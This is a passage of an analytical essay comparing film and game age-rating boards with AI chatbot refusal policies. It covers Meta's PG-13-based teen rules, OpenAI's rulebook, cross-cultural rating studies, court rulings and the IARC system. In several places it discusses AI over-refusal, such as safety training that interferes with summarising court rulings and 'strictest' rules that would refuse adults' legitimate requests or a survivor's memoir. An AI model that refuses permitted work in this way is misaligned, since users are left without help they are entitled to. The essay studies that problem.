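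The model that answers can also change during a conversation. In 2025 ChatGPT began routing messages that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. That October, after an update to GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI routed some of these messages to that model instead. Testing one model on questions about self-harm outside ChatGPT could therefore give different results from those ChatGPT's users saw.

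Refusals can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. A novelist halfway through a horror story could have found that the assistant refused more or fewer graphic scenes than it had the day before, even with no change in the written rules. A film's rating, by contrast, normally stays the same until someone submits the film again.

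Better examples in the rulebook would make such shifts easier to detect. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the October 2026 version for including many new examples with "overdetermined answers", meaning several considerations point the same way. A model can get those right without learning where the limit is. OpenAI could add an equivalent of the borderline scenes in the BBFC's consultation by writing a set of stories like the one on the train, each slightly more explicit than the last, and explaining where the model should stop and why.

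## What carries over from film ratings to a chatbot

OpenAI wrote its own limits on sex and gore, but Meta tried to use a rating board's standards. On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that the American PG-13 rating would guide what teenagers see on Instagram. Its AIs were also to avoid age-inappropriate responses that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie", according to Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*.

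Meta's rule for teenagers is a refusal norm based on a film rating. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that its assistant, Meta AI, may therefore decline some questions and direct teenagers to other resources. The rule also covered Meta's AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities. A later update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) notes that in January 2026 Meta announced it was pausing teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Since then the rule has mattered mainly for the assistant.

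### The dispute over PG-13

The Motion Picture Association owns the PG-13 trademark. It objected on the day of the announcement and sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. In December Meta changed "guided by the PG-13 rating" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+", and the two sides settled on 31 March 2026. According to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to mention PG-13 much less often and to add a disclaimer that the association had not rated or endorsed anything on Instagram.

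The settlement dealt with only one of the association's two complaints. The trademark complaint was about reputation. *How Instagram's 'PG-13' branding for teens unraveled* (Jacobs and Holtermann, 2026) reports that the association's lawyer argued that people unhappy with Meta's automated sorting would start to doubt film ratings too. That could happen no matter how good Meta's software was, since no filter pleases everyone.

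The other complaint was about method. The ten parents on the American board watch every film in full and vote on a rating, which the filmmakers can appeal. Meta relies on software with some human review. The settlement didn't change this difference, and Meta said that its policies were not changing. Meta also kept its AI rule but replaced "a PG-13 movie" with a movie "rated for ages 13+". So the settlement doesn't show whether a film standard can work for a chatbot.

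Meta's rule always differed somewhat from PG-13. Jacobs and Holtermann report that Instagram already hid near-nudity, suggestive poses and violence from teenagers, although PG-13 films can contain all three. Meta also enforces its standard, and applies it to older teenagers. PG-13 is advice in American cinemas, where a 17-year-old can see an R-rated film alone, but Meta places everyone under 18 in the 13+ setting and requires a parent's permission to leave it.

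### American guidelines in other countries

The AI rule started in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Meta then extended the teen settings, including the AI rule, to more countries, as it announced in *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) and *Instagram Teen Accounts in APAC Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings* (2026). In both posts, Meta cites the American association's public guidelines and feedback from parents but names no local board.

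For German readers, heise online's *Instagram's Teen Accounts Get a Movie-Like Update* translated PG-13 as roughly FSK 12, the German film board's rating for ages 12 and up. That equivalence is fair on average but fails for some films, such as *The Expendables 3*, which was rated PG-13 in the United States and 16 in Germany. A company that applies PG-13 in other countries therefore applies both the American board's age threshold and its view of how much each kind of content should count.

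Feedback from parents could correct for this. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) reports that the company collected more than 3 million ratings of Instagram content from thousands of parents around the world. Meta also asked parents in the United States and Britain about posts it had recommended to teenagers, and fewer than 2% of those posts drew objections from a majority of the parents. A post that 45% of parents objected to would not count towards that figure. Meta doesn't give separate results for each country, and the parents judged public posts, not AI replies.

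Meta may soon have less freedom to change the standard. In August 2026 it announced an agreement with 52 American attorneys general, subject to court approval, in which it promised to keep its film-inspired 13+ settings (Meta, 2026). Most of the terms last ten years. If the American board's idea of PG-13 drifts in that time, as it seems to have done for violence, Meta's settings could stay close to the 2025 version.

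### No finished work to judge

The Australian board watched all of *Gladiator II* before rating it, and audiences saw the same film the board had rated. An assistant has to decide whether to answer a request before it has written the reply, and the next person who makes the same request may get a different reply.

A chatbot's rating would be much weaker evidence about any one reply than a film's rating is about the film, because it would describe a range of possible replies. Those replies can differ greatly. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models on the same prompts in several South Asian languages, and a given model's replies to a given prompt received the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict measure, because one odd label counts as disagreement, and some of the inconsistency may come from the AI judge rather than the replies.

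Rules based on counting also transfer badly. A PG-13 film can generally use the f-word once, which makes sense for a work that lasts about two hours. Instagram's staff had to decide whether to allow one use in every clip of a few seconds. They chose to stop recommending clips with strong swearing, but not to hide them. An assistant answering a direct request has no such middle option, since its reply either includes the word or doesn't.

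A chatbot has no finished work to classify, which weakens the case for copying a board's categories but also makes outright refusal harder to justify. A board may have to refuse a film that cuts would ruin, as the BBFC did with *Visions of Ecstasy*, but a model can write an acceptable version from the start with almost no extra effort.

Another approach is to rate the chatbot as a product. The American film board is unlikely to do this, since it rates professionally produced films and not user-generated content. App stores, however, put age labels on chatbot apps, as on other apps. Google's Play store uses the IARC questionnaire, which produces ratings under local boards' criteria, so one chatbot can have different age labels in different regions. A higher label in one region doesn't mean that the chatbot answers differently there, since the model may be the same. The developer of an ordinary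 game also knows what the game contains when filling in the questionnaire, whereas a chatbot's developer can describe only what the model is supposed to write.

### The user takes part

A film shows everyone the same scenes, while a chatbot writes what the user asks for and can make the user a character in it. For adults, this is a reason to refuse less than film ratings might suggest. Content advice exists partly to prevent unwelcome surprises, and an adult who asks for a gory scene expects gore.

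Playing a part in a scene may call for more caution with teenagers, if it affects them more than watching does. Meta acted as though it does. Mosseri and Wang said teenagers could use only characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and not romance, although romance is ordinary in PG-13 films such as *The Notebook*. OpenAI also has special limits on immersive roleplay with teenagers. These policies are precautions and don't measure harm.

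Games are a partial precedent for chatbots, because boards already rate works in which the player acts. But a game's developer has usually written the scenes in advance, so a board can inspect them.

The user also experiences the refusal itself, which has no real equivalent in film. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety limits, found that how the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in users' ethical judgements, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A board's records can help a company decide which scenes to allow, but they offer little guidance on how to refuse one.

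### Guessing who is asking, and why

Age ratings assume that somebody can check a viewer's age, but Meta often guesses it. In November 2026 Meta expanded its age detection worldwide, and it moves people it judges to be 13 to 17 into teen accounts even if they signed up as adults, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

Even a fairly accurate system can mistake many adults for teenagers. Suppose a service has 900 adult users and 100 teenagers, and its software correctly flags 90% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It will flag 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of those it flags will be adults. It will also miss ten teenagers. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever adults greatly outnumber teenagers. Instagram asks people it suspects of being teenagers to verify their age, which should correct some of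 the mistakes.

Until that happens, an age limit amounts to a refusal for adults mistaken for minors, and boards very rarely refuse works to adults. A company that applies film ratings by guessing users' ages is therefore stricter than the boards it copies, at least with those people. It is too lenient with the ten missed teenagers. Which mistake is worse depends on the content. Hiding a crude joke from an adult does little harm, for example, and so does showing it to a 16-year-old.

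Boards don't need to know why someone wants to see a film, but an assistant's user may have a purpose that changes the right answer. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) looks at models that summarise Swiss Federal Court rulings, some of which contain violent and sexual content. The concern is that safety training interferes with this work. Some passages may be as graphic as an adults-only film, but the court still needs the summary. Film ratings are therefore far too strict a guide for professional uses.

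### Private replies

Anyone can look up a film's rating and complain about it, as people did over *Mary Poppins*, but very few people can check what an assistant told a teenager. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that supervising parents see up to ten topics from the past week, but not the teenager's messages or the assistant's replies. Meta lists a topic even when the assistant didn't answer, so parents can't tell from the list whether it refused.

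Since October 2026, parents have been able to switch a teenager in the Meta AI app from the default 13+ setting to the stricter "Limited Content" setting (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). But they have to choose without seeing the replies that either setting produces.

Because a chatbot conversation is private, an adult who reads a horror scene there can't upset strangers or expose a child in the next seat to it. There is therefore less reason to refuse to write the scene than to ban a film. But privacy also means that nobody outside the conversation will notice a bad reply to a teenager or a needless refusal, so the provider has to look for both.

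Chatbots produce far too many replies for people to review, and automated judges apply their own standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared how several models graded the same English replies. Their grades were fairly close on violence. In another category, one judge, Haiku, rated most replies unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. This resembles two rating boards giving different weight to the same content. A company that replaces a panel of parents with software still has to choose whose standard to use, and that choice is harder to see.

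### Facts as well as fiction

Meta's test is whether a reply would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and up. It works reasonably well for stories but badly for factual information, which is much of what people ask an assistant for. A 15-year-old may badly need detailed advice on contraception, or on what to do when a friend has taken too much of a drug, even though that advice would be strange dialogue in most films.

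The same test can also be too lenient, as Instagram's staff noticed with stunts. A PG-13 film can show Tom Cruise riding a motorcycle off a cliff, but parents worry more about amateur tricks that a teenager could copy, so Instagram avoids recommending clips of them. An assistant that explained how to do such a trick would be closer to the amateur clip than to the film.

Film ratings are poor evidence for whether a chatbot should give or refuse a factual answer, because companies need to know what people are likely to do with the information, and boards seldom have to consider that. Meta has separate rules on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating for its AI characters, which is more sensible than relying on the comparison with films.

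### Do people in different countries disagree about AI replies?

Boards' disagreements about films would matter less for chatbots if people everywhere judged AI replies alike. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for cultural differences in eight sets of ratings of safety, offensiveness and similar qualities. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. In six of the eight sets, a rater's zone helped predict ratings even after accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

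Four of the sets contain AI output, but two of those can't show disagreement about the same items:

| Dataset | What people rated | Did different groups rate the same items? | Did culture add to the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | Yes, in the United States and India | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| DIVE | 1,000 AI images | Yes, but the groups were unbalanced | No (p = 0.58) |
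| PRISM | Each participant's own chat | No | Yes (p = 0.012) |
| CulturalFrames | AI images | No, each culture had its own | Yes (p < 0.001) |

If Brazilians and Poles rate different chats, a difference in their ratings may come from the chats rather than the raters. DICES-990 is therefore the best evidence here, because many of its 119 raters judged the same chats, with about 52 ratings for each conversation.

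Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how often a majority in only one cultural group would call an item unsafe. If *k* of a group's *n* raters call it unsafe, they take the probability of a majority, *H*, to be the chance that a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) variable exceeds 0.5. For two groups, the probability that only the first has such a majority is:

*S* = *H*₁ × (1 − *H*₂)

An item counts as culturally sensitive if *S* is above 0.5 for one of the groups. For example, all five raters from one group found a social media post attacking the Catholic Church harmful, while none of the eight from another did. That gives *H*₁ = 0.984 and *H*₂ = 0.002, so *S* is about 0.98.

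By this measure, 130 of the 990 chatbot conversations, or 13%, were culturally sensitive. Indian raters alone called 107 of them unsafe, and American raters alone called the other 23 unsafe. If the two groups differed only in their cut-offs, all their disagreements would go the same way. Most did, so the Indian raters seem to have been stricter overall. The 23 exceptions could mean that the groups weigh some content differently, or they could be due to chance, because the 0.5 threshold lets in many uncertain cases. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the share of sensitive items across the datasets from roughly 10% to about 3%.

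Country also explained little of how strict individual raters were. In DICES-990, adding raters' cultural zone to the statistical model reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 7.6%, and the average across datasets was about 5%. These figures may understate the disagreement because the model, like Leenders and Eliashberg's regression, can't detect a difference between two groups that are equally strict but object to different things.

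*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between American and German raters on any of five scales, including toxicity and helpfulness. The study had 1,095 people rate replies from a shared set of 1,761, which an uncensored model had written to prompts about gender. However, men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating.

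Germans and Americans may still disagree. For toxicity, the estimate for Germans was 7% lower odds, with a p-value of 0.325. This implies a 95% range from about 20% lower to 8% higher, so the national difference could be as large as the one between men and women. The Germans also read translations, and gender stereotypes are not the main source of disagreement between the two countries' film boards. A study of sex scenes and violent fiction might find a larger difference.

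*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used an AI judge to score models' replies to children against separate cultural rules for China, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Every model scored highest under the Nigerian rules, and most scored lowest under those for India or Pakistan. Because an AI judge gave the scores, they measure how well the replies fit written rules, not whether Nigerians and Pakistanis would disagree about a reply.

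People in the same country also disagree a great deal. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferred replies varied significantly within each of the five countries it covered. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity was low even among women alone, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A company that knows only a user's country therefore knows little about how that user would judge a reply.

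## Whether disagreement rules out a single policy

An AI company that serves many countries could apply the same refusal norms in all of them. The boards' disagreement seems to count against this, and the argument has four steps:

1. Competent boards disagree about who should see the same works.
2. No neutral fact, meaning one that every board would accept as settling the matter, shows which board is right.
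3. Nobody may impose a standard on people unless a neutral fact shows that the standard is right.
4. Therefore nobody may impose one standard on everyone.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which is easy to leave out. The argument needs a principle to get from claims about how things are, namely that boards disagree and that nothing settles who is right, to a conclusion about what a company may do.

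### Error, circumstances and values

Some disagreements among rating boards come from factual errors rather than different values. PEGI first rated *Stardew Valley* 7 because the publisher hadn't disclosed the game's casino. A board that knew about the casino would have disagreed with PEGI, and PEGI would have been wrong. After boards correct such an error, one standard could apply everywhere.

Local circumstances can also produce different ratings from the same standard. *Mary Poppins* got a PG in Britain for a discriminatory term. Suppose a board in another country shares the British board's view of such language, but no child there has heard the word. It could rate the film suitable for all ages without disagreeing with the British board. In both countries, a company could apply one rule against slurs that the audience would recognise, even though the results would differ.

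If two boards had the same information and faced the same circumstances, they would disagree only if their values differed. Some boards do differ in their values, such as those in Scandinavia, which are more inclined to restrict violence than sex.

But rating tables make boards appear to disagree more often than they do. Sweden rated the comedy *Sex Tape* 7 and Britain rated it 15. As with *The Big Sick*, both ratings could be correct, because Sweden's board judges only harm, while Britain's also judges suitability.

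### Whether there is a right answer

A question can have a right answer even when people disagree about it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They are equally good at arithmetic, but one calculates shares of $43 and the other $45. The bill still has a correct division, and the disagreement changes only how confident each friend should be in their answer.

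Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the "equal weight" view, on which each peer should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. If the Swedish and British boards were peers, both should therefore move towards a rating between 7 and 15. Their disagreement would push them towards a common answer, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument against a single policy requires.

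Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) rejects the equal weight view. Kelly argues that someone who has judged the evidence correctly needn't give way merely because an equally able person has misjudged it. On Kelly's view, the board that judged the evidence correctly could keep its rating, but that wouldn't justify two separate standards either.

It's also doubtful that the boards are peers. Denmark has consulted panels of children, and Singapore's regulator has not studied how children develop, so they have different evidence. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, and so may not regard each other as equally good judges of it. Boards that weigh sex and violence differently may not regard each other as equally good judges of content either.

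J. L. Mackie makes a better argument from disagreement in *Ethics* (1977). He accepts that people also disagree about science, but says this is because they are guessing from inadequate evidence. Moral codes seem to differ because people have grown up with different ways of life. If that is the best explanation, the codes are unlikely to be better and worse attempts to describe the same moral facts.

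The claim that no neutral fact settles disagreements among film rating boards is plausible for judgments of suitability, since nobody expects an experiment to show whether a sex joke matters more than a punch. The claim is much weaker where boards say they are preventing harm, because studies could show which scenes frighten or upset children.

### When a common rule is fair

The third step is too strong, because it would rule out national policies as well as global ones. If nobody may impose a standard without a neutral fact to support it, the British board may not impose its ratings on Britain, because British people disagree about films too. The same would be true of Singapore, whose regulator says its citizens increasingly disagree about what the common standard should be.

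A defender could reply that a country, unlike a company, has democratic authority over its citizens. That is a good reason for a company to obey national law, but a much weaker reason to follow a board's advisory rating or the company's own guess at what most people in the country would like.

Some rules are also legitimate even though no fact makes them correct. Nothing about traffic makes the left side of the road the right one to drive on, but a country has to choose a side. A model likewise has to do something when a user asks for a sex scene, so some policy is unavoidable.

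In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argues for the more reasonable principle that free people who reason carefully will still reach different views about religion, morality and how to live. One cause is that people can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, as the boards do with sex and violence. Rawls calls the result "reasonable pluralism" and regards it as a permanent feature of free societies.

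Rawls concludes that a society whose citizens have different outlooks can still have common rules, but its most basic rules need reasons that all citizens could reasonably accept. Citizens might support the same rule for different reasons, one religious and another secular, which Rawls calls an overlapping consensus.

Rawls was writing about the constitution of a democratic state, and a company's refusal norms are far less coercive. A user refused by one assistant can often try another, while nobody in Australia may legally sell a film that the Board has refused. Even so, the principle is a useful replacement for the third step. Most people, whatever their religion, could accept a restriction on something because it harms a child, but not because most people in the company's home market find it distasteful.

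Under this principle, the argument counts more heavily against some single policies than others. A worldwide refusal to write explicit fiction denies it to every adult who wants it, while a worldwide willingness to write it provides it only to adults who ask. The permissive policy isn't neutral, because some people believe that such material corrupts even willing readers and that the community should protect them. But it leaves those people free to avoid the material themselves, whereas the restrictive policy gives adults who want it no such choice.

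This difference mostly disappears for children. Parents who think a scene is unsuitable for a 13-year-old have a serious complaint if the assistant writes it, and those who think it's harmless have at least some complaint if the assistant refuses.

### What European courts decided

In the *Handyside case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether one country may ban a book that its neighbours allow. *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex, had appeared in Denmark and 11 other European countries. In 1971, London police seized about 1,200 copies of the English edition. A court convicted the publisher, Richard Handyside, of possessing obscene books for gain, and the authorities destroyed the copies.

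The English appeal court heard seven experts for the prosecution and nine for Handyside, who disagreed widely. Handyside argued that nobody could be certain the book would "deprave and corrupt" children when so many qualified people denied it. The court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction. It didn't think disagreement among competent people prevented it from applying one standard.

Handyside then argued before the European Court of Human Rights that a ban could hardly be necessary when most of Europe let the book circulate. The judges ruled against him by 13 votes to one. They found no "uniform European conception of morals" and held that national authorities were better placed to decide what protecting morals required because they know their own societies. Lawyers call the leeway this gives national authorities the margin of appreciation.

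The ruling allowed Britain to restrict the book but didn't require any country to do so. The judges also kept a common minimum, under which freedom of expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", any restriction must be proportionate, and the Court has the last word. The countries may have disagreed less than Handyside suggested, because some foreign editions left out passages that the English court had objected to.

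Judge Mosler, who dissented, found it hard to understand why local morals required a measure in London but not in other parts of the United Kingdom. A Scottish magistrate had acquitted a Glasgow bookseller, and the authorities in Northern Ireland had taken no action. The police had also stopped less than a tenth of the print run. The uncensored book came out in Britain in 2014, according to EachOther's *The Little Red Schoolbook*.

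The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Wingrove v. the United Kingdom* (1996) applied similar reasoning to religion. By seven votes to two, the judges upheld the British board's refusal to classify the film *Visions of Ecstasy*, which the board passed uncut 16 years later. They found too little common ground among European countries to conclude that blasphemy laws were unnecessary in a democracy. They held that states have wide leeway to restrict speech on morals and religion, but little to restrict political speech.

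The director, Nigel Wingrove, had proposed selling the video only in licensed sex shops, in a box that described its contents, so that only consenting adults would see it. The judges replied that people copy and lend videos, so it could still reach viewers it would offend. This reasoning applies less well to a chatbot's private reply, because most replies never leave the conversation. If a user does copy a reply and pass it on, the next reader would be offended by what the user did with it.

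In his separate opinion, Judge Bernhardt said he had watched *Visions of Ecstasy* and wasn't convinced that Britain should have banned it. He voted to uphold the ban anyway, because he thought an international judge should intervene only if a national decision can't be reasonably justified. Deciding what should happen to a film is different from deciding who should make that choice. The boards' disagreement gave Bernhardt a reason to let Britain decide, but it didn't change his opinion of the film. An AI company often can't defer in the same way, because no national authority has ruled on the request.

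### British discs in Germany

The European Court of Justice's *Dynamic Medien Vertriebs GmbH v Avides Media AG* (2008) involved two boards. Avides Media imported Japanese cartoons on disc from Britain, where the BBFC had rated them 15, and sold them by mail order in Germany. A competitor sued because German law banned mail-order sales of discs without a German age label.

The judges accepted that Germany's rule obstructed trade but held that EU law allowed it. Ideas about how to protect children may vary with "moral or cultural views", so Germany didn't have to accept a British rating. An English court later relied on the ruling to uphold Britain's ban on supplying unclassified videos, according to Panopticon's *Video recordings*.

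Both countries had ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. CRIN's *Dynamic Medien Vertriebs GmbH v Avides Media AG* quotes a passage from the case that dismisses the suggestion that this made their rating criteria equivalent. Countries can agree on a principle such as protecting children from harmful material and still disagree about almost every film, so a company can't produce a worldwide policy just by citing a treaty that nearly every country has signed.

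The European Court of Justice let Germany set its own standard for children, but with conditions. The examination had to be easily accessible and reasonably quick, and anyone whose disc the examiners refused had to be able to challenge the decision in court. The judges also noted that adults could still buy unlabelled discs in person. A country could therefore have its own standard if the procedure was fair and the standard went no further than necessary.

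In April 2026 the same court limited what such a standard may contain. A 2021 Hungarian law had restricted minors' access to content portraying homosexuality or gender reassignment. According to *CJEU Case C-769/22 / Opinion*, a page from the EU's rights agency (FRA), broadcasters had to place programmes mainly about these subjects in "category V" and show them only between 10 pm and 5 am.

The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that states have leeway to define what could impair a child's development (*Values of the European Union*, 2026). But it found that Hungary had discriminated by assuming that any portrayal of these subjects was harmful, whatever it contained, and that Hungary couldn't use its national identity as a justification. Sorbán notes in *CJEU* (2026) that the judges treated the EU's founding values as legally binding.

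These rulings show that judges can take moral disagreement seriously and still keep common rules. Germany could have its own age labels, but Hungary couldn't use a label to treat a group of people as harmful. The rulings bind states, and Europe's courts were deciding how far to supervise national authorities, so they don't determine what a company should refuse.

### The most puritan community

American judges faced a problem closer to the one chatbots raise, because a website reached the whole country at once. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 set fines and prison terms for commercial websites that made sexual material that was "harmful to minors" available to children. Juries would judge the material partly by "contemporary community standards", which differ between, for example, rural Mississippi and Las Vegas.

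At the time, a website generally couldn't keep its content out of a particular place. A federal appeals court therefore concluded that every site would have to satisfy the "most puritan" community in the country or put its material behind an age check, and upheld an order blocking the law.

In the US Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), eight of the nine justices agreed that varying local standards weren't enough by themselves to condemn the law. They disagreed about why:

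| Justices | View of local standards online |
|---|---|
| Thomas, Rehnquist and Scalia | Publishers who reach every community must respect each one's standards, or use a medium that can target places |
| O'Connor and Breyer, in separate opinions | Courts should use a national standard |
| Kennedy, Souter and Ginsburg | The problem is real, but its size depends on what the law covers |
| Stevens, dissenting | The least tolerant communities would control what everyone else can see |

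The law remained blocked while lower courts examined its other problems. JURIST's *Child Online Protection Act dead after high court declines to hear* (2009) reports that the law never took effect and that the litigation ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's last appeal.

Thomas objected that the law's opponents hadn't identified a single item whose legality would depend on where the jury sat. The boards' records contain many such items for films. However, the law exempted works with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. O'Connor thought this exemption would protect sex education wherever a case was heard, so communities that disagreed about sex education might still reach the same result.

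Kennedy made the general point by asking, "community standards as to what?" Communities can disagree widely about one kind of content and hardly at all about another. His question is a good way to approach refusal norms, because a company doesn't have to justify a single policy for every sensitive topic at once.

Stevens described how a rule meant to protect speech could end up restricting it. Courts originally adopted community standards, which average over a community's members, so that neither a juror's personal taste nor an unusually sensitive person would decide a case. But when a publisher has to satisfy every community at once, the most sensitive community decides what it can publish.

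### Strictest, median and most lenient

A company that wanted one standard could use the strictest of the boards' ratings for each work, the most lenient, or the median. The seven European ratings of *Sex Tape*, with "all ages" counted as 0, were 0, 7, 7, 12, 12, 14 and 15. The strictest is 15 and the median is 12.

Applying each rule to all 12 films in Gledoskop's comparison gives these results:

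| Rule | *Sex Tape* | Average distance from the seven *Sex Tape* ratings | Mean age, 12 films | Films closed to a 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 15 | 5.4 years | 15.1 | 9 |
| Median | 12 | 3.9 years | 13.2 | 5 |
| Most lenient | 0 | 9.6 years | 3.0 | 0 |

The strictest rule is stricter than any of the seven countries because their boards weigh content differently. The highest national average was 14.3, in the Netherlands, and no country closed more than seven of the films to 14-year-olds. The strictest rule takes its rating of *Sex Tape* from Britain and its rating of *The Expendables 3* from Germany and Austria, so it combines British caution about sex comedies with German caution about action films, which no single country does.

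Always using the most lenient rating has a different fault. It would apply French standards to everyone, because France's rating was the lowest or tied for lowest for every film.

The median is the age closest to the boards' ratings overall, and no single board can pull it to an extreme. But it still differs from most of their ratings. An age of 12 for *Sex Tape* is too strict for France, Denmark and Sweden and too lenient for Britain and Austria. The median also depends on which boards are included. For *The Expendables 3* it is 12, but if Luxembourg joined and copied Germany's 16 without assessing the film itself, it would rise to 13.5.

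The strictest rule blocks many more items as the number of boards grows. Suppose that 40 boards each object to 5% of items, and that one board's objection to an item makes another's no more or less likely. Each board accepts an item with probability 0.95, so all 40 accept it with probability 0.95^40, or about 0.13. The strictest rule would therefore block about 87% of items, although each board objects to only 5%.

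Real boards aren't independent. They object to many of the same things, and some copy each other, so one item often uses up many objections. The total depends heavily on how much they overlap:

| How the 40 boards' objections overlap | Share blocked by the strictest rule |
|---|---|
| Independent | 87% |
| Five independent groups of eight boards that always agree | 23% |
| Only 10% of items are controversial, and each board objects to a random half of those | 10% |
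| All boards object to the same items | 5% |

Each board objects to 5% of items in every row. In the third row, a rule that blocked only items that more than half the boards object to would block about 4% of items, while the strictest rule would block 10%.

Boards rank games in much the same order, which suggests that the works they object to overlap considerably. Differences in how boards weigh types of content reduce that overlap, because a board worried about sex and a board worried about violence object to different works. If no two boards objected to the same work, 20 boards would be enough to block everything. The 87% figure is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

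For adults, the refusal rate is what matters, and it is far lower than 5%. The IARC tool refused about one Australian game in 650. If 40 boards each refused that share independently, the strictest rule would withhold 6% of games from adults, nearly 40 times as many as any one board. Refusals would realistically overlap more than that, but a company that combined every country's refusals would probably still withhold more from adults than any of those countries does.

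### The case for one policy

A single policy is easier to predict than one that varies by country. A novelist could learn one set of limits, and a deployer could sell the same writing tool in ten countries without testing ten versions. Wingrove complained that nobody could reliably predict what an English jury would consider blasphemous, and users would have a similar problem if an assistant's limits changed at each border. This benefit isn't decisive, because a company could publish clear rules for each country, and a single vague rule would still be hard to predict.

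Equal treatment is a stronger reason for a common rule. If a 19-year-old in Oslo can get a love story about two women from an assistant, it is hard to justify refusing the same story to a 19-year-old in Singapore because of where they live. Mosler's objection about Glasgow and London has the same basis. But a company could also treat people equally by refusing everyone, so equality doesn't show how strict the rule should be.

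The best reason for a single policy is that it can protect minorities from local censorship. A national standard usually reflects what a majority wants, and the Hungarian law shows how a majority can describe its dislike of a group as child protection. People who live where schools and broadcasters avoid a subject may most need an assistant that will discuss it. A common rule that no country's disapproval can override would help them.

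This protection works only if the common rule is permissive. A company that used the strictest standard would apply a rule like Hungary's everywhere, and minorities in tolerant countries would lose stories that their own boards allow. So the case for a single policy supports only a guaranteed minimum of what an assistant will do and a short list of what it will never do.

### A shared core of prohibitions

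Sexual material involving children is the clearest item for that list, and it is where OpenAI's rules already come closest to the boards'. People with very different religious and moral views support banning it, so the ban is a good example of Rawls's overlapping consensus.

Agreement alone doesn't justify a prohibition, just as disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no answer. Many countries once agreed on punishing homosexuality, which was unjust. The ban on sexual material involving children has support beyond agreement, because making such images can involve abusing a child, and realistic fakes can victimise the children they depict. Sexual images of real adults who haven't consented are also a strong candidate for a ban, because the person shown is harmed whatever the viewer's culture.

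Not all sexual violence in fiction belongs on the list. Boards agree that it matters, but they still rate films that contain it and let adults watch them. A company that used this agreement to justify a ban would be much stricter than the boards.

Countries broadly oppose sexual material involving children, but their laws differ on whether drawings and written stories count as illegal. A company still has to decide whether a serious novel may describe a character's abuse without sexualising the child, and general opposition to such material doesn't settle where to draw the line.

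The strictest board's rule is easier to defend for material that every board objects to, because following it there blocks no more than following any other board's rule. It blocks more only where the boards disagree, and there an AI following it could refuse a survivor's memoir along with material that nobody defends. A company can limit such refusals by writing an exception for these works into the prohibition itself, so that the exception applies in every country.

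## How one system could apply different local standards

An AI company could let its refusal norms vary by place, within limits set by a guaranteed minimum and a short list of prohibitions. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) already applies many countries' standards to video games at once. An assistant could do the same with requests, though it would have some of the same faults as the IARC system.

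### One questionnaire, many ratings

A game gets its ratings in five steps, according to PEGI and IARC itself:

1. The developer submits the game to an online store that uses the system.
2. As part of the submission, the developer fills in a questionnaire that combines the criteria of all the participating boards.
3. Software turns the answers into a rating for each region, immediately and free of charge.
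4. The store shows customers the rating for their own region.
5. After release, the boards' staff check a selection of games, using keyword searches, download charts and complaints. If a rating is wrong, they send the stores a correction.

PEGI's reviewers examine games sold on disc before the publisher may print a label. That was easier when PEGI issued about 1,500 licences a year. It now issues about that many a day, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026). IARC's *The International Age Rating Coalition* puts the system's total at more than 19 million games and apps. The gaming platform Roblox is about to join, but Apple's store and Steam, the largest shop for PC games, remain outside PEGI's system.

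The ratings depend on developers keeping their descriptions accurate. Microsoft requires developers to complete the questionnaire for every product in its store and to retake it if the content changes. If a developer gets a rating directly from a board, that rating can replace the automatic one.

### A farming game in Europe and Australia

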